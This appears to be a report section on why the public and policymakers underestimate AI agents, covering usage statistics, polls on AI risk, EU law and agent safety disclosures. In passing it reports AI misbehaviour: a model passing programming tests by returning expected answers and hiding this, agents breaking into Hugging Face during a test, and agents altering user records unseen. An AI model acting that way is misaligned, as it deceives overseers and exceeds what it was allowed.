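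People who use assistants may see less of what their agents do than people who use companions. Feng and colleagues inspected the code of both kinds of program, without running it, and found that both can act while the user is away. In a companion called pulse, a timer starts the model and lets it explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if it rests, the program saves a note about the interval, which the model reads later and may mention to the user. An assistant called Sentient uses the time to merge duplicate records about the user and resolve contradictions between them, and the user just gets slightly different answers the next day.

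## Other reasons people underestimate AI: old models, free tiers and simple tasks

Unlike the people in those studies, most people have never encountered an agent, and that alone might explain why they underestimate agents. Someone who has only seen a weak model do simple tasks may well conclude that AI can only do simple tasks, even if the model wasn't deferential.

Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, made a well-known version of this argument on X in April 2026. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reported that he saw "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". The first of his two reasons for this gap is that many people tried the free tier of ChatGPT once, perhaps a year earlier, and still judge AI by it. They also watch videos in which its voice mode answers simple questions badly, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

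Even people who pay for the newest models can also underestimate AI, because recent progress has been greatest in technical work such as programming and mathematics. A subscriber who wants help with searches, writing and advice sees little of that progress. Karpathy said it was uneven partly because computers can easily check technical work, which helps in training, and partly because businesses pay well for such work.

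### An old model under a current name

In April 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era and gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. Willison (2026) thought many people would not realise this, because they would expect the smartest AI to be the one they can talk to. Meanwhile, according to Karpathy, OpenAI's best paid Codex model could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base. Users who found voice mode weak were right, but they were wrong if they assumed that OpenAI's other products were no better.

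OpenAI has since fixed this problem. In July it introduced GPT-Live, which passes harder questions to a stronger model (Willison, 2026). But people who gave up on voice mode in the spring may still have their old impression of it. A survey of voice users before and after the change wouldn't isolate the effect of ability, because the assistant's manner changed too. A preview version interrupted Willison to laugh at things he hadn't meant as jokes, which he found condescending.

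Expert opinions also go out of date quickly. In remarks collected by Willison, Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents "just don't work" and that fixing them would take about a decade. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and basically worked since. His October remark was about something somewhat different, agents that could replace an employee, but he also said then that Claude Code and Codex were no net help on one of his own programming projects. Anyone who still relied on his October opinion a few months later would have underestimated coding agents, even if they had never chatted with an assistant.

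Even people who pay for the best available model are somewhat behind. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that employees of the big AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them. These employees' warnings are often about progress that nobody outside the companies can check.

### How few people use agents

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The table combines adoption figures from Vaughan's (2026) summary of the study, which has the same title, with output figures from Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Output is measured in tokens, and the last column gives Codex's share of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output for each group.

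| Group | Share using Codex | Codex's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% in 28 days | 16.5% |
| Users in organisations | 17.3% in 28 days | 63% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all, every week | 99.8% |

Agents produce a lot of text but few people see it, so the columns give very different impressions of how common agents are. If both figures for individuals cover the same people and period, fewer than 1% of them received the 16.5% of output that came from Codex. On average, each Codex user then got at least about 20 times as much text from Codex as the average person got from ChatGPT ((16.5/1) / (83.5/100)).

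Their use is growing quickly. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. By July, OpenAI's agents had passed 10 million weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). That is still only about 1% of the 900 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in February. (Other companies have agents too, so the share of people who use any agent is higher.)

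Paying users are also a minority. Search Engine Land reported that in February OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. Together they made up between 6% and 7% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Estimates for the United States depend heavily on the method. *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) reports that only about 3% of Bank of America's customer households pay for AI. But Parks Associates' *AI is moving beyond free* reports that 22% of consumers in households with internet access say they use a paid version. The survey counts people whose employers pay, and those payments wouldn't appear in household bank records.

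People also rarely think of agents first when they think of AI. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February which type of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while fewer than 0.5% named agents. This suggests that many people would answer a question about "AI" with a chatbot in mind, though it doesn't establish what they think agents can do.

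The same survey limits how much the deferential persona can explain. About 51% of the adults said they do not use chatbots, so an assistant's manner can have influenced them only indirectly, for example through friends or the news. If they underestimate agents, the main reason is probably something else. They are also unlikely to learn otherwise from experience soon, since only 4% of them thought it very or extremely likely that they would use a chatbot in the next year.

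### Why simple tasks reveal so little

In a poll of 2,021 American adults, 80% of AI users had used AI to look up information or ask for recommendations, 59% to write or edit text, and 37% for data analysis or programming, according to Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026). The last figure is higher than Karpathy's argument might suggest, but it presumably includes people who only asked a single question about a spreadsheet.

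Everyday tasks are a poor test of an AI model because weak models already do them well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an older model writes an acceptable email 95% of the time and a newer one 99% of the time, while the older model finishes 5% of day-long programming jobs and the newer one 60%. The newer model is then 0.60/0.05 = 12 times as likely to finish a programming job, but only 0.99/0.95 ≈ 1.04 times as likely to write an acceptable email. However polite the emails are, a user would need to see about 60 acceptable ones in a row to get as much evidence that the model is the stronger one as from a single finished programming job, because (0.99/0.95)⁶⁰ ≈ 12.

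Even people who constantly use the best models can be unaware of some of the models' abilities. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) describes asking GPT-6 Astra to make a trailer for his book on AI. He had not known that the model could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it used Blender to build an animated scene. It also wrote a script, generated voices, music and sound effects, and delivered the trailer in 45 minutes.

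Mollick also asked Claude Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the writer Umberto Eco's Milan library in 3D without a floor plan. The model worked out the layout of the rooms from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots and marked each as certain, a guess or unknown. Mollick estimates such projects would have taken people weeks. He also stresses that he chose the projects and knew enough about the subjects to notice errors and ask for better versions.

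He calls the gap between what models can do and what almost anyone does with them a "capability overhang". Like the deployment overhang that Anthropic sees in its own data, this gap is in how people use models, and it need not come from underestimating them.

The Blender example, however, is a real underestimate. Lack of access can't explain it, because Mollick had the model all along but had not given it a task that called for Blender. He also observes that AI tends not to volunteer specialist approaches, such as design methods, unless the user knows to ask. So one part of deference, waiting for instructions, may matter here, because it means users discover only the abilities they think to ask for. An assistant that proposed ambitious projects might surprise them sooner, whether its tone was humble or boastful.

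### Doubters, power users and resisters

Axios divides people into three camps. Doubters still think of AI as glitchy chatbots and viral failures. Power users run agents around the clock. Resisters understand AI, believe they know where it is heading and want nothing to do with it, so avoiding AI is not a sign that someone thinks it is weak.

Experience may explain only part of the difference in opinion between doubters and power users. Axios cites an Anthropic report in which experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often, which fits an explanation based on experience. But people who use agents also differed from other people before they started. Bowley and Wadford found that households earning over $125,000 and younger generations made up the largest share of those paying for AI. Someone who already expects a lot from AI is also more likely to buy a subscription, so high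 expectations may lead to access as well as result from it.

Work use shows the same problem. Among employed AI users, 38% of those on free tiers used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for it themselves and 76% of those whose employers provided it. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) says it is unclear whether employer-provided access increases work use or workers seek out paid tools because they need them.

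No one appears to have surveyed agent users and chat-only users on how well an agent would do on the same tasks, then checked their estimates against its results. Chat-only users would plausibly give lower estimates, but the evidence for this is mostly observations by power users such as Karpathy.

Access seems to explain opinions about danger less well than opinions about ability. *The people who use AI the most are also the most worried* (Olson, 2026) shows that chatbot use falls from 66% in the youngest age group to 23% in the oldest. Yet Pew Research Center (2026) found that in every age group, between 61% and 65% of people think AI is advancing too quickly.

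### When experience leads to overestimates

Power users can also misjudge AI if they watch an agent succeed at programming and expect the same success on open-ended work, where even the best models do worse.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) gives a way to describe such inferences, called the human generalization function:

b(x | x′, f).

Here b is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, after seeing its response to another question, x′. In experiments cited in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people were fairly good at predicting a person's performance on one task from their performance on another, but poor at doing so for a language model. They also assumed that what is hard for people is hard for the model.

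A better model can therefore produce worse results, because its users may make worse decisions about when to rely on it. For example, an older model might get 80% of programming tasks and 30% of strategy memos right. Its user sees it fail at programming and never trusts it with a memo, so 20% of its work is wrong. A newer model might get 95% and 40% right. Its programming impresses the user, who now gives it equal numbers of both tasks, so (5% + 60%)/2 = 32.5% of its work is wrong.

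This makes it harder to measure underestimation by the gap between the camps. Suppose a doubter expects an agent to complete 20 of 100 assorted office tasks, a power user expects 80, and it completes 55. Their estimates are 60 tasks apart, but the doubter underestimates the agent by only 35, and the power user overestimates it by 25. Both may still be right about the tasks they know best. The power user's experience is more relevant to judging the risk of cyberattacks, though, because finding weaknesses in software is among the technical skills that have improved most.

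### Separating access from manner

If lack of access is the whole cause, a blunt chatbot should mislead people as much as a deferential one of equal ability. If manner is the cause, people with equal access should give different estimates depending on which chatbot they used. The table gives invented estimates for an agent that completes 70 of 100 tasks:

| Cause of the error | Deferential chatbot only | Blunt chatbot only | Deferential chatbot, then agent | Blunt chatbot, then agent |
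|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Manner, with a lasting effect | 30 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Manner, with an effect that fades on seeing the agent | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Showing people an agent should correct their underestimate of AI if limited access caused it, but it may also correct an underestimate caused by the assistant's manner, so it is a weak test of which explanation is right. Comparing the two chatbots before anyone has seen an agent separates the explanations.

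Even if people underestimate AI only because of the models they have had access to, one demonstration may not be enough to correct them. Someone who has seen AI succeed at 2 of 10 hard tasks might reasonably expect a success rate of 20%. One impressive success would raise that to 3 of 11, or 27%. Watching an agent complete 14 of 20 representative tasks instead would raise it to 16 of 30, or 53%, which is still too low. But if they learn that the earlier results came from an obsolete model, they can discard them and estimate 70% from the 20 new tasks alone.

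Researchers could test this cheaply by telling some people how old the model they last used was, then asking everyone to estimate what current agents can do. People told the model's age should give higher estimates than the rest if old models are a large part of the problem, but about the same estimates if the problem is entirely the assistants' deferential manner.

The access explanation can also account for underestimation that grows with agents' autonomy. People who know AI only through chat would not raise their estimates as agents became more independent, even if the persona effect D were zero.

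Existing data can't settle how much of the underestimation comes from limited access and how much from assistants' deferential manner. The usage figures establish that most people have little or no experience of agents, which the access explanation requires, but they don't record what those people believe about AI or how deferential their assistants are.

A company could test both explanations by giving a random selection of its free users an agent for a month and randomly assigning everyone a deferential or a plain assistant. Random assignment would keep differences between people who choose agents and people who don't from biasing the results.

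Comparing only people with equal access to agents could still understate the effect of an assistant's manner, because manner may influence who gets access. A bookkeeper who takes an obliging assistant for a gadget might never try an agent, and would then underestimate agents because they had never used one. In a survey, this mistake would seem to come only from lack of access, even though the assistant's manner led to it. The experiment should therefore also offer an agent to the users who did not receive one, and count how many in each manner group accept.

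## What the public and policymakers believe about AI risk

Opinion polls in autumn 2026 found a lot of fear of AI in the United States, although very few Americans had used an agent. This suggests that obliging chatbots had not convinced most people that AI is harmless.

### What Americans told pollsters

In September, Quinnipiac University asked a national sample of adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

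Another poll that month asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

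The wording of a question can change the answers a good deal, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that each asked about AI differently. It includes only surveys with random samples, because polls that anyone can join are sometimes badly wrong. All five found more negative than positive views. The table shows one of them, a June survey by Pew, with two of the September results.

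| Question | Negative answer | In between or no opinion | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% equally both | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 53% more harm | 13% no opinion | 34% more good |
| How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast | 27% about right | 8% too slow |

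How concerned people are doesn't show how likely they think a risk is, though. Roser takes Quinnipiac's figures to mean that 73% of Americans believe AI could threaten human survival, but someone can be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction, and two people who give the same answer may have very different chances in mind. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June that came closer to asking for an estimate. In it, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.

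These results rule out a simple version of the hypothesis, in which polite chatbots have left most people unworried about AI, but a smaller persona effect is still possible. Only about half of American adults use chatbots, so if the chatbots' manner reduced the share of concerned users by 10 percentage points, the national figure would fall by only about 5 points. In that case, Quinnipiac's 73% would have been about 78% with blunter chatbots, and a poll alone can't detect such an effect.

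Polling trends also show little sign of a large effect. Pew first asked its question in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and found about two concerned people for every excited one. By June 2026 there were more than five. (The 2021 wording was slightly different and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs".) TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that chatbot use rose from 33% to 49% of adults in the last two years of this period. If chatting with obliging assistants strongly reassured people, concern should have fallen as use spread, unless something else was raising it faster.

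The share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups presumably use much the same assistants, so the assistants' manner can't easily explain the difference. Politics and the news are likelier causes.

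Concern about AI may also come from distrust of the companies, since someone who finds an assistant harmless could still worry about what its owners will do. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Fear of future AI and views of present AI

Quinnipiac's results may still be consistent with the hypothesis, because the pollster asked about "future AI systems". People might fear a machine they expect in 2040 and still dismiss the assistant on their phone, along with any agent that runs on the same model. In that case, the assistant's deferential manner would affect when they expect the danger to arrive.

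Some results fit this reply. In a survey reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 18% of Americans said that AI already heavily influences their daily routine, and another 45% expected it to within five years. Most people, then, did not report heavy influence yet, but they may be right about their own routines, and AI can influence a routine without being dangerous.

Jain's poll gives better support. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without naming it. That leaves about 2% who did both. Among voters who thought extinction likely, the share who named AI was therefore about

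2/27 ≈ 7%,

compared with 4/73, or about 5%, among everyone else. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anything from about 4% to 11%. Either way, most people who said that AI would probably kill everyone gave other issues priority. They may think the danger is remote. They may also doubt that politicians can do anything about it, or may have chosen "likely" without much thought. The poll also came before the July incident.

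People are also wary of everyday uses of AI, which counts against the reply. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of adults are uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who are comfortable. Adults are generally open to AI that does administrative and medical tasks, but most don't want it to work without human oversight. They are most willing to let it translate for patients and least willing to let it decide insurance claims. People evidently distinguish between AI that helps and AI that decides, so their concern does rise with autonomy to some extent, but the survey can't establish whether it rises enough.

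Some evidence also suggests that people have underestimated AI's progress. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in March, a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This result relies on people's memory of their earlier expectations. It also doesn't identify the cause of their surprise, since progress also surprised Cotra, who forecasts it professionally.

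Few polls mention agents specifically, but a Quinnipiac University Poll did in September. In it, 52% of respondents worried more about people who use AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm.

The question asks people to compare the risks from misuse and from agents, so it doesn't measure how concerned they are about each. Someone who rates misuse at 80 out of 100 and agents at 70 gives the same answer as someone who rates them at 80 and 5. The categories also overlap, because a criminal can use a capable agent to break into a bank. The result therefore does not establish that most people see AI as a tool that is dangerous only in the wrong hands.

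In February, hardly anyone thought of agents first when asked about AI, but by September 33% of the public feared agents more than human misuse. The September poll came soon after public warnings about rogue agents. Apparently, people can learn to fear agents from the news without using one, whatever their chatbot is like.

*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 American adults in April about the present abilities of AI agents. Participants thought of the most advanced agents they knew of and rated statements about them, such as whether agents take the initiative in conversation and whether they act with purpose and follow their own intentions. Participants readily described current agents as socially intelligent, based mainly on what agents visibly do and much less on any belief that agents have intentions. This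 agrees with other signs that people think AI is clever but has little will of its own.

The study counted chatbots and robots as agents, so it doesn't isolate systems that carry out long tasks. But if people judge by visible behaviour, they should change their minds when they see an agent act.

None of these surveys tests whether people know what agents can do now. A question with a known answer would help, such as whether AI agents have ever broken into another company's computers without being told to.

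### What policymakers know

Researchers know much less about policymakers. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state governments, notes how little is known about what policymakers consider when they legislate on AI. The study analysed reports by state AI committees, compared the risks in them with those in the research literature, examined the measures the committees recommended, and called for clearer terminology.

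Committee reports are good evidence of which risks legislators discuss but poor evidence for the hypothesis, because members and staff negotiate the text, and readers can't tell from it whether a member came to think AI harmless after chatting with an assistant. There appears to be no published survey in which legislators predicted what an agent would do, and no experiment that measured their beliefs before and after a demonstration.

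Officials could underestimate agents for two different reasons. One official may never have heard of the July incident. Another may have read a full account of it but wrongly infer that the model behind her office assistant would never do such a thing, because the assistant always asks before it changes a document. A factual briefing should correct the first official's estimate but might not change the second's. She might need to see the same model working in a scaffold.

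Researchers could use this difference by briefing a random half of a group of officials, then asking everyone to estimate how often a particular agent breaks its instructions. If the briefing removed nearly all the error in their estimates, ignorance would be the main problem. If a large error remained, researchers could test whether it was greater among officials randomly assigned a more deferential assistant.

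Policymakers also have sources of information that most chatbot users lack. Bengio and colleagues wrote their report mainly to help officials, with advice from more than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and from international organisations. An official who relies on such advice has less need to judge agents by a chatbot's tone, although not every official will read the report.

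Officials may see serious danger from AI and still leave the rules weak. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. A minister who is worried about agents may postpone a law because they do not know which rules would reduce the risk, or because they fear that their country will lose business to its rivals.

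### How European law treats agents

Laws record what legislators thought they needed to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, has no separate category for agents, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains. An agent's legal treatment depends on who provides and deploys it, its purpose, what it does, where people use it and the Act's risk classification of that use.

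The EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately, so an agent built on another company's general-purpose model involves what *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls "two distinct regulatory objects". The model's developer has one set of duties, which become stricter if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations or the European Commission designates the model. The company that provides the agent and the business that deploys it each have their own duties, which are heaviest when the Act classes the system as high-risk.

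*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The classification depends far more on what a system is used for than on how autonomously it works. If a small firm builds an agent on Claude to match invoices to payments, Anthropic has duties for the model, but the firm's agent is probably not high-risk, even if it works unattended for days. A much simpler program that ranks job applicants generally is high-risk, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

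*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls this a basic flaw. The Act's rules depend on the provider's intended purpose and on reasonably foreseeable misuse, but an agent works out new steps towards its goal as it runs. In the July incident, for example, OpenAI intended to test its agents' hacking skills in isolation, and a regulator could not have learned from that purpose that they might break into Hugging Face.

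The paper also argues, less convincingly, that autonomy is not a matter of degree, and that the Act therefore misunderstands agents when it describes AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy". But one agent can have more autonomy than another, as the scale by Feng and colleagues reflects. The Act's definition also covers systems whose output influences "physical or virtual environments", so legislators did not write the law only for programs that answer questions.

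The Act's history makes it unlikely that polite chatbots caused its gaps. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and the proposal already relied on intended purpose, an established idea in European product law. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models. Chatbots may have drawn their attention to these models, but few agents worked well in 2023, so legislators had little to underestimate. The gaps seem more likely to have arisen because lawmakers applied a familiar legal method to a technology that then changed.

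### What companies disclose about agents

Officials who want safety information about a particular agent often can't find it. At the end of 2025, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for eight kinds of public safety information on each of 30 prominent agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. It found no published internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no sign of outside testing for 23.

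Most existing safety information is about models. Only four products had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the model alone can mislead a careful reader, because a model that refuses harmful requests in chat may still act harmfully once it has tools, as happened in experiments by Khursheed and colleagues.

The amount of missing information also varies with the type of agent:

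| Type of agent | Safety items with no public information | Typical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat products with tools | 42 of 96 (44%) | Lower, often with a wait for the user after each set of actions |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) | High, with little chance to intervene |
| Business workflow agents | 69 of 104 (66%) | Often high once a company has deployed them |

So the public knows least about the types of agent that tend to have the most autonomy. This could make people's errors in judging agents grow with the agents' autonomy, even if every assistant were blunt. The comparison is rough because it covers only three groups, and the chat products come mostly from large AI companies with more resources for publishing. A developer may also have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private.

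*The 2025 AI Agent Index* identifies one problem with the chat interface itself. ChatGPT Agent uses the same window to answer simple questions and to act on the web, so users may not realise when a request will have real consequences. The Index inferred this from the design and did not test it on users. If the inference is right, the confusion comes from the familiar window, and a less humble assistant in that window would confuse users just as much.

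Companies can also use the image of a helpful assistant when arguing about rules. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists which automated visitors they accept. Perplexity, which makes a browser agent called Comet, says its user-driven agents may ignore this file because AI assistants "work just like a human assistant". Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. A regulator who accepted Perplexity's comparison might treat an agent like an ordinary customer, though a customer can't visit thousands of pages in a few minutes. There is no evidence so far that the comparison has persuaded any regulator.

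### The dispute over the word "tool"

The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025) disagrees in *AI is not an agent*. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, and regulates and reflects on its own conduct, which machines can't currently do. In her view, the word "tool" makes clear that people choose the purposes and should stay in control. She also rejects "collaborator", citing critics who argue that only parties with comparable moral responsibility can collaborate.

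Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, also distrust talk of AI agents, but for a different reason. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things, not a quantity inside a model that developers can increase. People may disagree about whether the same chatbot has it. Companies have an incentive to encourage the attribution, because people who see a model as an agent may blame the model for harm instead of the company. The argument is also a problem for defenders of the word "tool", because if agency depends on how people treat a system, no fact about the system alone makes that word correct.

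Critics of the word "tool" point to how AI systems behave. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers grow AI systems through training and can't simply choose to make them docile. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it also hid this cheating in other files. Neither the users nor Anthropic wanted it to cheat, but training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. According to the website, systems are likely to become more driven as developers train them on harder tasks. The July incident is a more serious example of such behaviour.

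Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Margaryan requires an agent to reflect on its conduct, while the critics only require it to keep pursuing an outcome and find its own means. A system that meets only the critics' definition can still cause harm that nobody intended.

Responsibility for what an AI system does doesn't depend on whether people call it an agent. A dog has its own aims, and the law can still make its owner pay when it bites someone. Similarly, a court could accept that an AI agent chose its own route to a goal and still hold the company that ran it liable. People who worry about blame and people who worry about unwanted behaviour could therefore support the same liability rule.

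Both sides also make a claim about how words affect people, and the evidence for either claim is weak. Hou and colleagues tested whether humanlike language shifts blame away from companies. Participants read about harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and then ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility. Combining the texts on language models and recommendation systems, Hou and colleagues found evidence that humanlike wording did not change how much responsibility people gave to any of the three. For language models alone, this held for developers, but the results for users and the AI were inconclusive. The experiment did not test the word "agent" itself.

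The critics' fear that calling AI a "tool" hides its danger is no better supported, since the tool video described earlier did not clearly lower people's ratings of AI. The choice of word may matter more in a statute, where a definition can decide who has to test a system before selling it.

### How much concern is warranted

Whether Americans are too worried about AI or not worried enough depends on how large the risk is. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend largely on changes in people and organisations, which is a reason to expect slower effects than AI's abilities alone would suggest. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, rearrange their work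 and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

If they are right, someone who expects AI to change working life slowly may not be underestimating it. Kapoor and colleagues also think the gap between easily checked and open-ended work is growing, so a manager who doubts that an agent could run her department may be well informed.

Slow adoption does much less to protect people who never adopted the technology. One company's test was enough for OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, which did not have to reorganise its business around them first. For attacks of this kind, the justified estimate of risk can rise almost as fast as the agents' abilities. This may be why Kapoor and colleagues, who don't assume that AI will become superintelligent, call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

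A general question about AI risk combines different dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warranted risk rating for the next two years is 20 out of 100 for mass unemployment and 50 for serious cyberattacks by agents, and that a voter rates both at 35. Her average is correct, but she overestimates the first risk by 15 points and underestimates the second by 15. A poll that asked only how worried she was about AI would miss both errors.
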